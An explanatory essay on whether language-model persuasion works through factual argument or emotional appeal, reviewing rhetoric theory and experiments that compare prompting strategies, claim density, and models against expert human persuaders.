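# Do Language Models Persuade Through Emotional Appeal or Through Argument?

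## What the question means and how persuasion is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. When researchers have told these models to argue for one side of an issue in conversations with people, the people's opinions have moved, on average, towards that side. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit the facts and arguments the model supplies, while others credit its confident manner and the number of claims it makes, regardless of their quality. Another view is that emotion and commitment matter most when people have to do something, such as give money, rather than just agree.

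Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers who enter its centre. A resident who doubts the idea discusses it with a chatbot whose operator wants her to support it. The chatbot could write that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar city after it introduced a charge. It could describe a seven-year-old with asthma who lives beside the ring road and spent the winter in and out of hospital. Or it could tell her that she has thought harder about transport than most people, and that people who think that hard usually end up supporting the charge. Each message might raise her support by the same amount, and her answer to a poll the next day would not show which one she had read.

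The resident is the persuadee, the person whose opinion or behaviour the model tries to change. The traffic message gives her an argument, which is a reason offered in support of a claim. The reason is that a charge cuts traffic, and the evidence is the figure from the other city. She can examine this argument and reject it if, for example, the two cities are not alike or traffic fell there because petrol prices rose. The asthma story is an emotional appeal, an attempt to persuade by arousing a feeling such as fear, pity, guilt or hope. Flattery also appeals to emotion, by making her feel good about herself.

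Personalization means adapting a message to what the persuader knows about the person being persuaded, such as their age, their politics or the reasons they have given. Arguments and emotional appeals can both be personalized, so personalization is not an alternative to either. If someone has mentioned that they drive to work, the model can cite figures on commuting times or tell a story about a commuter.

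### Argument, emotion and character

The usual names for these kinds of appeal come from Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he held that persuasion comes about through the argument itself (logos), the hearer's emotional state (pathos) or the speaker's character (ethos). Ethos requires speakers to come across as competent, decent and well disposed to the audience through what they say in the speech, not through their reputation. A chatbot that sounds knowledgeable and fair gains persuasiveness through ethos. Flattery is harder to classify because it stirs a feeling in the hearer (pathos) and makes the speaker seem friendly (ethos).

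Aristotle's logos includes arguments that only seem to prove their conclusion, because they persuade just as well as sound ones when nobody spots the flaw. If the chatbot had invented its traffic figure, the message would still be an appeal to logos.

Pathos is not the opposite of reason either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Judgemental and Non-Judgemental Accounts of Aristotelian Emotions* explains that Aristotle defines each emotion by what the person takes to be the case. Fear is directed at an apparent imminent harm, and pity at misfortune that someone did not deserve. If the belief changes, the feeling is likely to change too. The resident's pity should fade if she finds out the child does not exist. If the child is real but fell ill because of damp in the flat, she may still pity him, but her pity no longer counts in favour of the charge.

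Aristotle seems inconsistent about emotional appeals. He complains that earlier teachers of rhetoric dwelt on pity and anger, which he calls "outside the subject", and he compares rousing a juror's emotions to bending a ruler before measuring with it. One chapter later, he lists emotion among the proper means of persuasion. Scholars have proposed several ways to reconcile these passages. On one reading, he objects only to stock emotional appeals unrelated to the case, which would leave room for feelings that the facts warrant. Whether an irrelevant feeling makes a message manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute.

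### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists make a different distinction, based on how people process a message. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe a central route, in which people think carefully about the merits of what they hear, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on a cue such as an expert or attractive source, a pleasant mood or the length of the message. They call the careful thinking "elaboration". It comes in degrees and depends on whether people are motivated and able to think about the issue. Petty and Cacioppo predict that opinions changed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counterarguments.

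In a classic test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 American undergraduates a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Some students heard that the exam might start the next year, others that it might start in ten years, when it could not affect them. Some believed that the recording came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, others that a high-school class had prepared it. The recording gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. When the exam was a year away, students who heard strong arguments averaged about 0.6 on a standardized attitude scale and those who heard weak ones about −0.5, and the source made little difference. When it was ten years away, the source mattered more than the arguments.

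The experimenters chose the "strong" arguments because an earlier group of students had responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts. "Strong" therefore meant convincing to students who were paying attention, which is not quite the same as sound. This limits what we can conclude about reasoning from the result.

Aristotle's distinction between argument and emotion doesn't match the psychologists' distinction between the central and peripheral routes, because arguments can persuade by either route. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker who worries about tar may read the reasons and weigh them. A teenager who doesn't smoke may take the length of the list as a cue and think better of the brand without reading the reasons. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory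 as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment in which people who apparently were not weighing the content agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Petty and colleagues gave every student exactly eight arguments to rule out this effect.

Feelings can also persuade in more than one way. According to Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, an emotion can directly color a person's judgment of something, bias the thoughts that come to mind, or be examined as evidence. When people are hardly thinking, its effect depends on whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Flattery could therefore help the congestion charge with a resident who is barely paying attention, while the asthma story, being sad, might even count against it. For the story to help, she has to think at least enough to see that the charge is supposed to prevent such cases.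 Petty and Briñol make a similar point about fear appeals, which tend to succeed when people believe both that the threat is severe and that the recommended action will avert it. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, which pools results from 6,805 people, similarly found no significant overall effect of anger on attitudes, but positive effects where the arguments were strong and the anger was relevant.

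The question "emotion or argument?" covers both what the model wrote and how the persuadee responded to it, and an experimenter has to separate the two. A transcript full of statistics shows only what the model wrote.

### The standard experiment

Most studies of persuasion by language models share a basic design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments on British adults that use it. Each person receives a political issue at random, rates their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100, and writes a few words explaining the rating. A computer randomly assigns people to a persuasive conversation or a control group. In the persuasion group, a model instructed to win the person over to a particular position talks with them for two to ten turns. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine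 minutes. Immediately afterwards, everyone rates the same statements again.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average outcome between people who had a persuasive conversation and the control group. Researchers usually give it in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. Suppose 1,000 residents of the imaginary city are split into two groups of 500, and average support for the charge starts at 40 in both. After the conversation, the persuasion group averages 49. The control group, which heard no case for the charge, averages 42, perhaps because answering the questions once made some people think about the issue. The persuasion group rose by 9 points, but 2 of those would probably have come anyway, so the persuasive effect is 49 − 42 = 7 pp.

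Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it makes the groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody measured, such as stubbornness. One group may still start a point or so higher by chance, so researchers use the first rating to correct for that. People who quit halfway are a harder problem, because the conversation itself may have made them leave, and then the groups are no longer comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of people after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. When they reran the analysis as if nobody who left had changed their mind, their main results held.

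The meaning of the measured effect also depends on what the control group does. If its members have no conversation, the effect includes any general result of spending nine minutes with a chatbot, such as a better mood. To exclude such results, some experimenters have the control group chat with the same model about an unrelated subject.

An effect of 7 pp is an average, so it does not mean that 7% of residents changed sides. Every resident might have moved 7 points, or one in ten might have moved 70 while the rest did not move. Percentage points can also be confused with relative percentages. A second model with an effect of 8.4 pp is 20% more persuasive than the first, but the two differ by only 1.4 points on the scale.

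The rating is an attitude outcome, which records what people say they believe or support. A behavioural outcome records what they do after the conversation, such as signing a petition or giving money. Moving a slider takes little effort, and some people may move it because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see.

### Finding out why an effect occurred

An effect of 7 percentage points shows that the conversation worked, but not how. Researchers can study the mechanism in four ways, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

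One way to compare persuasion strategies is to randomize the model's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight prompts and drew one at random for each conversation. In the information prompt, they told the model to persuade with facts and evidence. In others, they told it to tell stories, to ask about the person's views and listen before arguing, to appeal to the person's own moral values, or to show that other people agree. In a plain prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Because they assigned the prompts at random, a reliable difference in average opinion between people who got different prompts must come from the prompts.

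But a prompt can change several things at once. Telling a model to use facts may also make its messages longer, drier and more confident, and in some of these models it increased the share of claims that were false. The comparison also depends on how well the model follows the instruction. If the storytelling prompt does badly, stories may be unpersuasive, or the model may tell them badly. Models also offer plenty of facts without being told to, so the plain prompt isn't a neutral baseline.

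Removing only one element gives a cleaner test. Hackenburg and colleagues showed the model some participants' initial ratings and written reasons and withheld them for others, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. The difference between the groups estimates how much that information added. They also replaced the conversation with a fixed 200-word message for some people, but this removed the back-and-forth, much of the text and most of the nine minutes all at once.

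Removing an ingredient to measure its effect can mislead when another can replace it. A model barred from using statistics might tell vivid stories instead and persuade nearly as well, and someone could wrongly conclude that statistics had never mattered. Ingredients can also depend on each other. If the asthma story persuades people only when a figure shows that the charge would clean the air, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the effect can't be divided between them.

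Coding transcripts means counting what the conversations contain after they end. Hackenburg and colleagues counted fact-checkable claims, which are statements specific enough to be checked against evidence, whether true or false. The number of these claims a persuader makes in one conversation is its claim density. A language model did the counting. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so coding can quite reliably describe what a model wrote.

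Correlations across transcripts are weak evidence of what moved the persuadees, because persuadees help to write the transcripts. Suppose half of them are curious and half are bored. The curious ones ask questions, get 12 claims from the model and shift by 10 points. The bored ones type "ok", get 4 claims and shift by 2. More claims would then go with more persuasion even if the claims changed no one's mind and curiosity caused the whole difference. Stubborn people can cause the opposite error if they provoke the model into making many claims that they then ignore. An experiment that removes claims from the model's messages for a randomly chosen group avoids both problems, which collecting more transcripts would not, because the groups being compared have about the same mix of curious, bored and stubborn people.

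Hackenburg and colleagues used a compromise. They averaged claim density and opinion over everyone who received the same prompt, then tested whether the prompts that produced more claims also produced more agreement. Because the prompts were assigned at random, differences between persuadees largely cancel out, but differences between prompts remain. If the prompt that yields the most claims also yields the most assured tone, the averages cannot show whether the claims or the tone persuaded people.

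False claims raise the same difficulty, since a model that makes more claims will usually make more false ones too. To test whether falsehood itself makes claims more persuasive, the researchers instructed one model to make information up. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, but its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so the test was fairly weak.

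Researchers can also ask participants why they changed their minds, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in an open text box after the second rating. The answers can show which points people noticed and which they regard as good reasons, and may suggest explanations the experimenters had not considered. But they are poor evidence of what caused the change, because people are more comfortable crediting the figures than admitting that a compliment swayed them, and they may simply not know. Petty and Briñol describe an experiment in which viewers saw an advertisement for a pen during either a humorous or a neutral television programme. The humorous programme made people like the pen more, whether or not they had a reason to think about pens. Those who would later choose a pen as a gift had such a reason, and the programme improved their opinion by prompting more favourable thoughts about the pen.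 It improved the others' opinion without changing their thoughts about the pen, so they would have had nothing to report if asked why they liked it more.

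## The view that facts and arguments do the work

According to this view, people of all political leanings move towards the evidence they see, and a language model persuades because it can produce a great deal of relevant evidence in a few minutes and answer whatever doubts a person raises. The resident who doubts the congestion charge would change her mind because of the traffic figures, and a chatbot with no figures or reasons to offer would have little effect on her opinion. Many researchers, however, have doubted that facts can change people's political opinions. Theories of politically motivated reasoning hold that people accept evidence that suits their side and find fault with the rest, so a persuader should appeal to their identity or values instead.

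If this view is right, models should persuade better when researchers tell them to concentrate on facts, and worse when researchers forbid them to use facts. Large experiments have found both effects, though some of the results are less clear-cut than the headlines suggest.

### Eight ways to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest comparison of strategies, in three experiments from December 2024 to May 2025. They used 19 models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The newest models they tested, GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok-3, are well behind the models people use now.

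The table compares each of the eight prompts with the plain, or "basic", prompt. It also gives each prompt's claim density in the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Strategy | What the researchers told the model to do | Difference from basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
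| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate, with many kinds of reasons and rebuttals | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or respected people | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about other people, with emotional details and some facts | −0.02 | 6.9 |
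| Moral reframing | Find out the person's moral values and connect the position to them | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask about the person's views and listen, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The margin of error on each difference is about 0.45 pp, so the norms and storytelling prompts did about as well as the basic one. The information prompt did clearly better, with a persuasive effect of 10.60 pp against 8.34 pp for the basic prompt, or 27% more. It beat the basic prompt by between 1.4 and 2.8 pp in all four rounds of conversations across the three experiments. Debate was the only strategy that did better than the information prompt, and only in the first round.

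This result supports the view that facts persuade, because the researchers had told the model to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". The results from the mixture prompt also support it. That prompt included the full information strategy and most of the others, and left the model free to combine them. With it, the models made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 22 with the information prompt alone, and were less persuasive.

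But the differences between prompts are small compared with the effect they all share. Even deep canvassing, the least persuasive strategy, moved people by nearly 7 percentage points. In one round of the first experiment, models using it made fewer than one fact-checkable claim per conversation on average. People evidently changed their ratings a good deal after hearing few checkable facts.

That is a problem for the view that checkable facts explain the whole effect. The view that arguments in general persuade people is less affected, because an argument need not contain anything to check. If the chatbot tells the resident that drivers ought to pay for the harm they cause, it gives her a reason she can weigh but nothing a fact-checker could look up, so a count of checkable claims would miss it.

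### What the number of claims explains

Prompts that produced more claims generally produced more agreement too. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.76 (0.77 in the accepted version) between a prompt's claim density and the average final rating of the people who got it. The 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one. The interval is so wide because the study compared only eight prompts, and even thousands more participants would hardly narrow it without more prompts.

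The slope looks more precise. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more agreement (interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, 15 extra claims would be associated with 4.5 percentage points more agreement, nearly half the persuasive effect of an average conversation in these experiments.

Adding 15 claims to a particular conversation would not necessarily make it 4.5 pp more persuasive, because the prompts differed in more than the number of claims. For example, the researchers also used the information prompt to tell the model to cite experts, use analogies, address common misconceptions and present its information "clearly and authoritatively". Any of these instructions could have made the model more persuasive.

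In the third experiment, something besides the number of claims seems to have affected persuasion. The information prompt produced on average 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt. Given the slope, this should have raised persuasion by 5.2 pp, but the actual gain was 2.8 pp. Deep canvassing produced only 2 fewer claims than the basic prompt, which should have lowered persuasion by 0.6 pp, but the actual drop was 3.5 pp. This may be because a model that asks questions in its first few turns has less of the conversation left for arguing.

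The norms prompt is the hardest result to square with the view that making more claims is enough to persuade people. It produced nearly 8 more claims per conversation than the basic prompt but was 0.9 pp less persuasive. Since the researchers had asked for local statistics and endorsements, many of these claims were presumably about who else agreed. The resident learns little about whether the charge would cut traffic from hearing that most of her neighbours support it. If that is why the claims didn't help, then persuasion depends on what the claims are about, as one would expect if people respond to reasons.

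A model that makes more claims than another isn't necessarily more persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and had a persuasive effect of 11.8 percentage points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and had an effect of 15.5 points. But both models made more claims and were more persuasive with the information prompt than with the other prompts, so telling a given model to use facts seems to help.

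Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation between conditions claim density could explain. A condition here means a particular combination of experiment, model, training, prompt and personalization. The researchers first predicted the number of claims from the condition, and then used that prediction to help predict people's final ratings. They compared the result with one calculation that ignored the condition and another that also used the average opinion change they would expect in it. The share explained is:

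share = (R² with claims − R² without) ÷ (R² with everything − R² without)

R² is the proportion of the variation in final ratings that a calculation accounts for. Suppose that people's first ratings account for 60% of the variation, that adding the predicted number of claims raises this to 60.44%, and that adding everything else about the condition raises it to 61%. The predicted number of claims then accounts for 0.44 points of the 1-point increase, or 44%. These inputs are invented, but the researchers did find a share of 44%, and a share of 75% among commercial models that had been through their developers' own training.

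The 44% describes differences in persuasion between conditions, not the share of persuasion that facts caused. It is also only a statistical relationship, since the conditions differed in more than claims. If one takes the slope at face value and extends it down to zero claims, the 5.6 claims in an average conversation account for about 1.7 pp of an average effect of 9.4 pp. Extending a straight line that far is risky, but it shows how much the share of the effect due to claims can differ from the 44%.

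Some support for the view comes from a method that wasn't designed to favor facts. Researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, it scored at least 12 possible replies, and the person being persuaded saw the one with the highest score. Among the open models, whose training the researchers could control, choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points, and the conversations also contained more claims.

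But they contained only 1.15 more claims on average. At 0.30 pp each, that comes to about 0.35 pp, so around 2 pp of the gain must have come from something else. The method may have picked more relevant claims, clearer explanations or a more agreeable tone. More relevant claims or clearer explanations would fit the view that arguments persuade people, but these results can't separate their effects from that of tone.

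The counts also depend on what a language model classifies as a claim, so the researchers repeated the analysis using participants' ratings of how much they had learned from the conversation. Across prompts, these ratings correlated with opinion even more strongly, at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. The counting method therefore probably did not create the pattern. The correlation is weaker evidence that learning caused the persuasion, because people may feel they have learned a lot from any conversation that impressed them.

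### Elections

Many people have never thought much about a congestion charge, but most voters already have a view of the presidential candidates, so elections are a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

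In the American experiment, conversations with 2,306 participants moved preferences by about 3 points on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris model than after one with the pro-Trump model. The equivalent gap was 8.4 percentage points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. These gaps combine the effects of two models arguing in opposite directions, because nobody in the election experiments had a neutral conversation. The effect of one model compared with a neutral control group would probably be smaller.

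The researchers did use a neutral control in another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The control group talked to a model that argued that cats are better than dogs. The persuasive conversations moved support for the measure by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial position. We would expect an effect that large on an unfamiliar question if information persuades people, since those who know little about a subject have more to learn. The effect could equally be large because people cared less about the answer.

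To find out how the models had persuaded people, Lin and colleagues listed 27 strategies. A language model suggested 16 of them and 15 came from earlier research on political campaigns, with four appearing in both sets. The strategies included giving evidence, listening, being polite, telling stories, name-calling, and stirring up anger or enthusiasm. Two language models then scored how much each conversation used each strategy. Conversations that were polite, factual and tailored to the person tended to be more persuasive. Those that attacked the other side or provoked anger did not.

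This is weak evidence against emotional appeals, as the referees pointed out in their published reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript that became the paper. One objected that the analysis was only correlational. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, noted that the researchers had instructed the models to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". A model with those instructions will seldom try to make anyone angry, and researchers can't learn much about a strategy from conversations that hardly use it. Nai and Vargiu also wrote that the list of 27 was "a bit like a hodgepodge", because some entries concern the content of a message and others its manner. For example, a model can answer an objection politely or rudely.

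Lin and colleagues left out the strategy of answering objections because its use depends on whether the persuadee objects, and people who object may be harder to persuade. But the same problem applies to some strategies they kept, such as giving evidence, which curious people are more likely to ask for.

The Canadian and Polish experiments included a better test. Lin and colleagues told some of the models, chosen at random, not to use facts or evidence. This made the models less persuasive on the main measure, people's preference between the two candidates.

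The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, the model arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it could not. This difference holds up after the researchers allowed for the large number of tests they ran. But banning facts made no clear difference to the share intending to vote for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. These results don't contradict the main measure, a 0–100 rating, because someone can move a long way towards Carney on that scale without deciding to vote for him.

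It isn't entirely clear what the ban on facts removed. The models under the ban also did less to make people think through the issue and answered fewer objections in advance, so the experiment varied the amount of argument as well as the number of facts. This hardly matters for the broad view that facts and arguments persuade people, but it does matter for whether a bare statistic persuades without the reasoning around it. The ban also can't have been complete, since the researchers could still rate the accuracy of what those models wrote.

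### Conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that facts can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, even though believers can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. They asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

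The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average in relative terms. In the first experiment, the difference from the control group was about 17 points on a 0–100 scale, which is much larger than the effects in most political experiments.

An obvious explanation is that the model could answer each believer's particular points. Someone who thinks that jet fuel could not have brought down the World Trade Center wants to know about steel and heat, which few friends or relatives can explain. But the model was also patient and courteous, and people may have trusted it because it was a machine. The treatment did not separate these possible causes, so the experiment could not show which of them mattered.

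The same three researchers tried to separate these explanations in *Just the facts* (2025), with 1,297 people and eight versions of the experiment. When they told the model to persuade without using counterevidence, the conversation had no detectable effect on belief, even though the instruction still allowed the model to be friendly, attentive and confident in tone. This is probably the best single result for the view that facts are what persuade people.

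A finding of no detectable effect leaves room for a small one. If the researchers divided people evenly, each version had about 160 participants. That is enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the original study, but a sample that size could easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 points.

Conspiracy theories may also be unusually well suited to factual argument. Evidence can settle whether astronauts landed on the moon, but traffic figures can't settle whether a city should charge drivers, because that partly depends on what is fair and who should pay. Facts may be necessary for persuasion only when the belief is about facts. This might explain why the conspiracy conversations had no measurable effect without counterevidence, while political conversations with hardly any checkable claims still shifted people's views by several points.

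### Whether the models are just bad at stories

The storytelling prompt may have been less persuasive than the information prompt only because the models told their stories badly. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this possibility and write that their evidence does not show that the psychological strategies are less effective in general. They suggest that people may see an AI as less empathic than a person.

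The wording of the storytelling prompt makes the objection more serious. The researchers told the model to begin with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online. No such person existed, and the consent form had warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. A neighbour's story about her own son's asthma has force with the resident because it is true and she lived through it, and the model's story had neither advantage.

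Deep canvassing has the same difficulty. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports a field experiment in which doorstep conversations of about ten minutes lastingly reduced prejudice against transgender people. Sharing personal experiences is an important part of such conversations between people, and a model has no experiences to share.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the models had followed their instructions. They had a language model read 1,000 conversations and score how strongly each one used every strategy. On average, conversations scored highest on the strategy that the researchers had assigned, though the researchers caution that no human checked these scores. The check shows that the models tried the assigned strategies, but not whether they used them well, since a clumsily told story still counts as storytelling.

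The gap between storytelling and other strategies did not shrink as models improved, which suggests that the problem isn't only that models tell stories badly. In one round of the first experiment, which used GPT-4o, storytelling beat the basic prompt by 0.75 pp. In the third experiment, where three of the four models were newer, it did 0.80 pp worse than the basic prompt. Either result could be due to chance. Deep canvassing went from 0.7 pp behind the basic prompt to 3.5 pp behind, a change that is harder to attribute to chance.

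This answer is weaker than it looks, though, because the newer models had become more persuasive with the basic prompt, under which they made nearly three times as many claims. Storytelling may have improved too, but by less than the basic prompt did.

Experiments without any AI are more helpful, because a language model's lack of storytelling talent can't explain their results. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, concludes that information shifts the views of people with opposing politics in the same direction and by similar amounts. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, found that messages with more information were more persuasive, and that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. These results make it more plausible that facts persuade because of how people think, and not just because models are good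 at supplying them. But we can't infer from them how facts would compare with an emotional appeal by someone talented at making one.

The objection also applies to the experiments that banned facts. A model arguing with a conspiracy believer without mentioning evidence may struggle where a priest, or an old friend who used to believe the same thing, would know what to say. Its failure shows that the model needed evidence to persuade, but not whether everyone does.

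Besides, none of the eight prompts asked for a straightforward emotional appeal, such as frightening people or making them feel guilty. The storytelling prompt asked for emotional details but also for relevant facts, and the debate prompt, which did fairly well, allowed appeals to crisis and national greatness alongside cost-benefit analysis. The ranking compares facts with listening, moral values, social norms and a certain kind of story, as models from 2024 and 2025 used them. A campaign could use it to decide how to instruct such a model, but the experiments barely tested appeals to fear and guilt.

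### An optimistic reading

Tom Stafford, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sheffield who writes the newsletter *Reasonable People*, draws an optimistic conclusion about people from this kind of evidence, even though the experiments are also a warning about machines. If models persuade mainly by giving people information, then those who change their minds are sensibly taking account of evidence they didn't have before. People who worry about persuasive AI often imagine instead that it finds and exploits hidden weaknesses in the human mind.

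The models in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* were polite and fairly accurate. One of the paper's referees wondered whether readers might find this mildly reassuring, given what voters otherwise get from cable news, social media and relatives. The referee also suggested that such models might make it easier for inattentive citizens to get accurate information.

A link between facts and persuasion supports the optimistic reading only if people weigh the facts. The results would look much the same if the resident had been impressed by how many figures the chatbot had, like the teenager who counts the reasons in the cigarette advertisement without reading them. Even if she does weigh the facts, the chatbot chooses which ones she sees. It could tell her truthfully that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar city, but leave out that it returned to its old level two years later. She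 would then be reasoning well from what she had been told, but her support for the charge would rest on the mistaken belief that the drop had lasted.

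## The view that quantity, confidence and the machine source do the work

On this view, much of a model's persuasive effect comes from how many points it makes, how confident it sounds and the fact that it is a machine. A chatbot arguing for the congestion charge can confidently make a dozen points in the time a neighbour needs to make two, and the resident may see little point in arguing back against a machine. People who hold this view accept that models give arguments, but they think weaker arguments would persuade people nearly as well if a machine made enough of them with the same confidence.

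Comparing models with human persuaders helps test this view, because a person can know the same arguments as a model but can't write as fast and isn't a machine.

### Models against people

Early studies found no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, which yielded 12 comparisons between models and people. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If it were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the models' lead would be half a point.

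The 12 results varied much more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that newer studies find models ahead of people because they put the best models into live conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, topic and format together, models did do better against people in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, and it also ranked the GPT-3 models above GPT-4, so I would not rely on it.

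If quantity matters, models should have less of an advantage over people in single messages than in conversations. A person writing a leaflet can spend all afternoon on it, so the model's speed doesn't help.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much better human persuaders. The first three studies measured opinions. They randomly assigned 4,055 people to discuss British policy proposals by text with a model or a human persuader, or to a control group that chatted with a model about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. The models all used the information prompt, which had done best in the 2025 experiments. A fourth study measured donations.

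| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
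| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, compared with the models' average of about 14 pp.

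These results also help answer a question left open by the experiments on strategy: whether storytelling did badly only because models are bad at it. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 pp. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies, possibly to suit the person they were talking to.

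For the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points below the models' in the same study.

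### Slowing the model down

In the first study, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To see what would happen if models matched the debaters' length and speed, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the models to a target of about 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

The delay was easy to impose, but models are bad at keeping to a word count. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day, using this rule:

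requested length = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations. The rule gives (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45, so the model is asked for 45 words from then on, which should bring its final average to 51. In practice, the messages averaged 55 words.

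The slowed models were 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones (interval 2.8 to 5.5). This eliminated the models' lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). People exchanged about as many messages with the slowed models as with the unrestricted ones, so the drop in persuasiveness didn't come from people ending the conversation early.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to slow or fast models, so the result shows that something about writing a lot, quickly, causes much of the models' lead over people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the cause is the number of claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation with the fast models to about 12 with the slow ones.

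If the 25 missing claims account for the whole loss, each contributed about 0.17 pp. That is just over half the 0.30 pp per claim measured across prompts in the 2025 experiments, but close to the information prompt's gain over the basic prompt in the third of those experiments, which was 0.16 pp per extra claim.

Diminishing returns could explain why the figure is lower here. A resident who has already heard 12 points about the charge is probably persuaded less by the next one than someone who has heard two. The 2026 analysis accounts for this by using the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling counts the same. If going from 37 claims to 12 reduces the effect by 4.2 pp, a doubling is worth about 2.6 pp. Going from 5 claims to 10 would then add roughly 0.5 pp per claim, and going from 20 to 40 would add only 0.13 pp per claim.

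Even 0.17 pp may overstate the effect of the claims, since the slowed models also lost their speed advantage and most of their words. A 55-word message has little room to explain a figure or answer an objection properly. Someone who thinks good arguments persuade people could say the restriction made the arguments worse as well as fewer.

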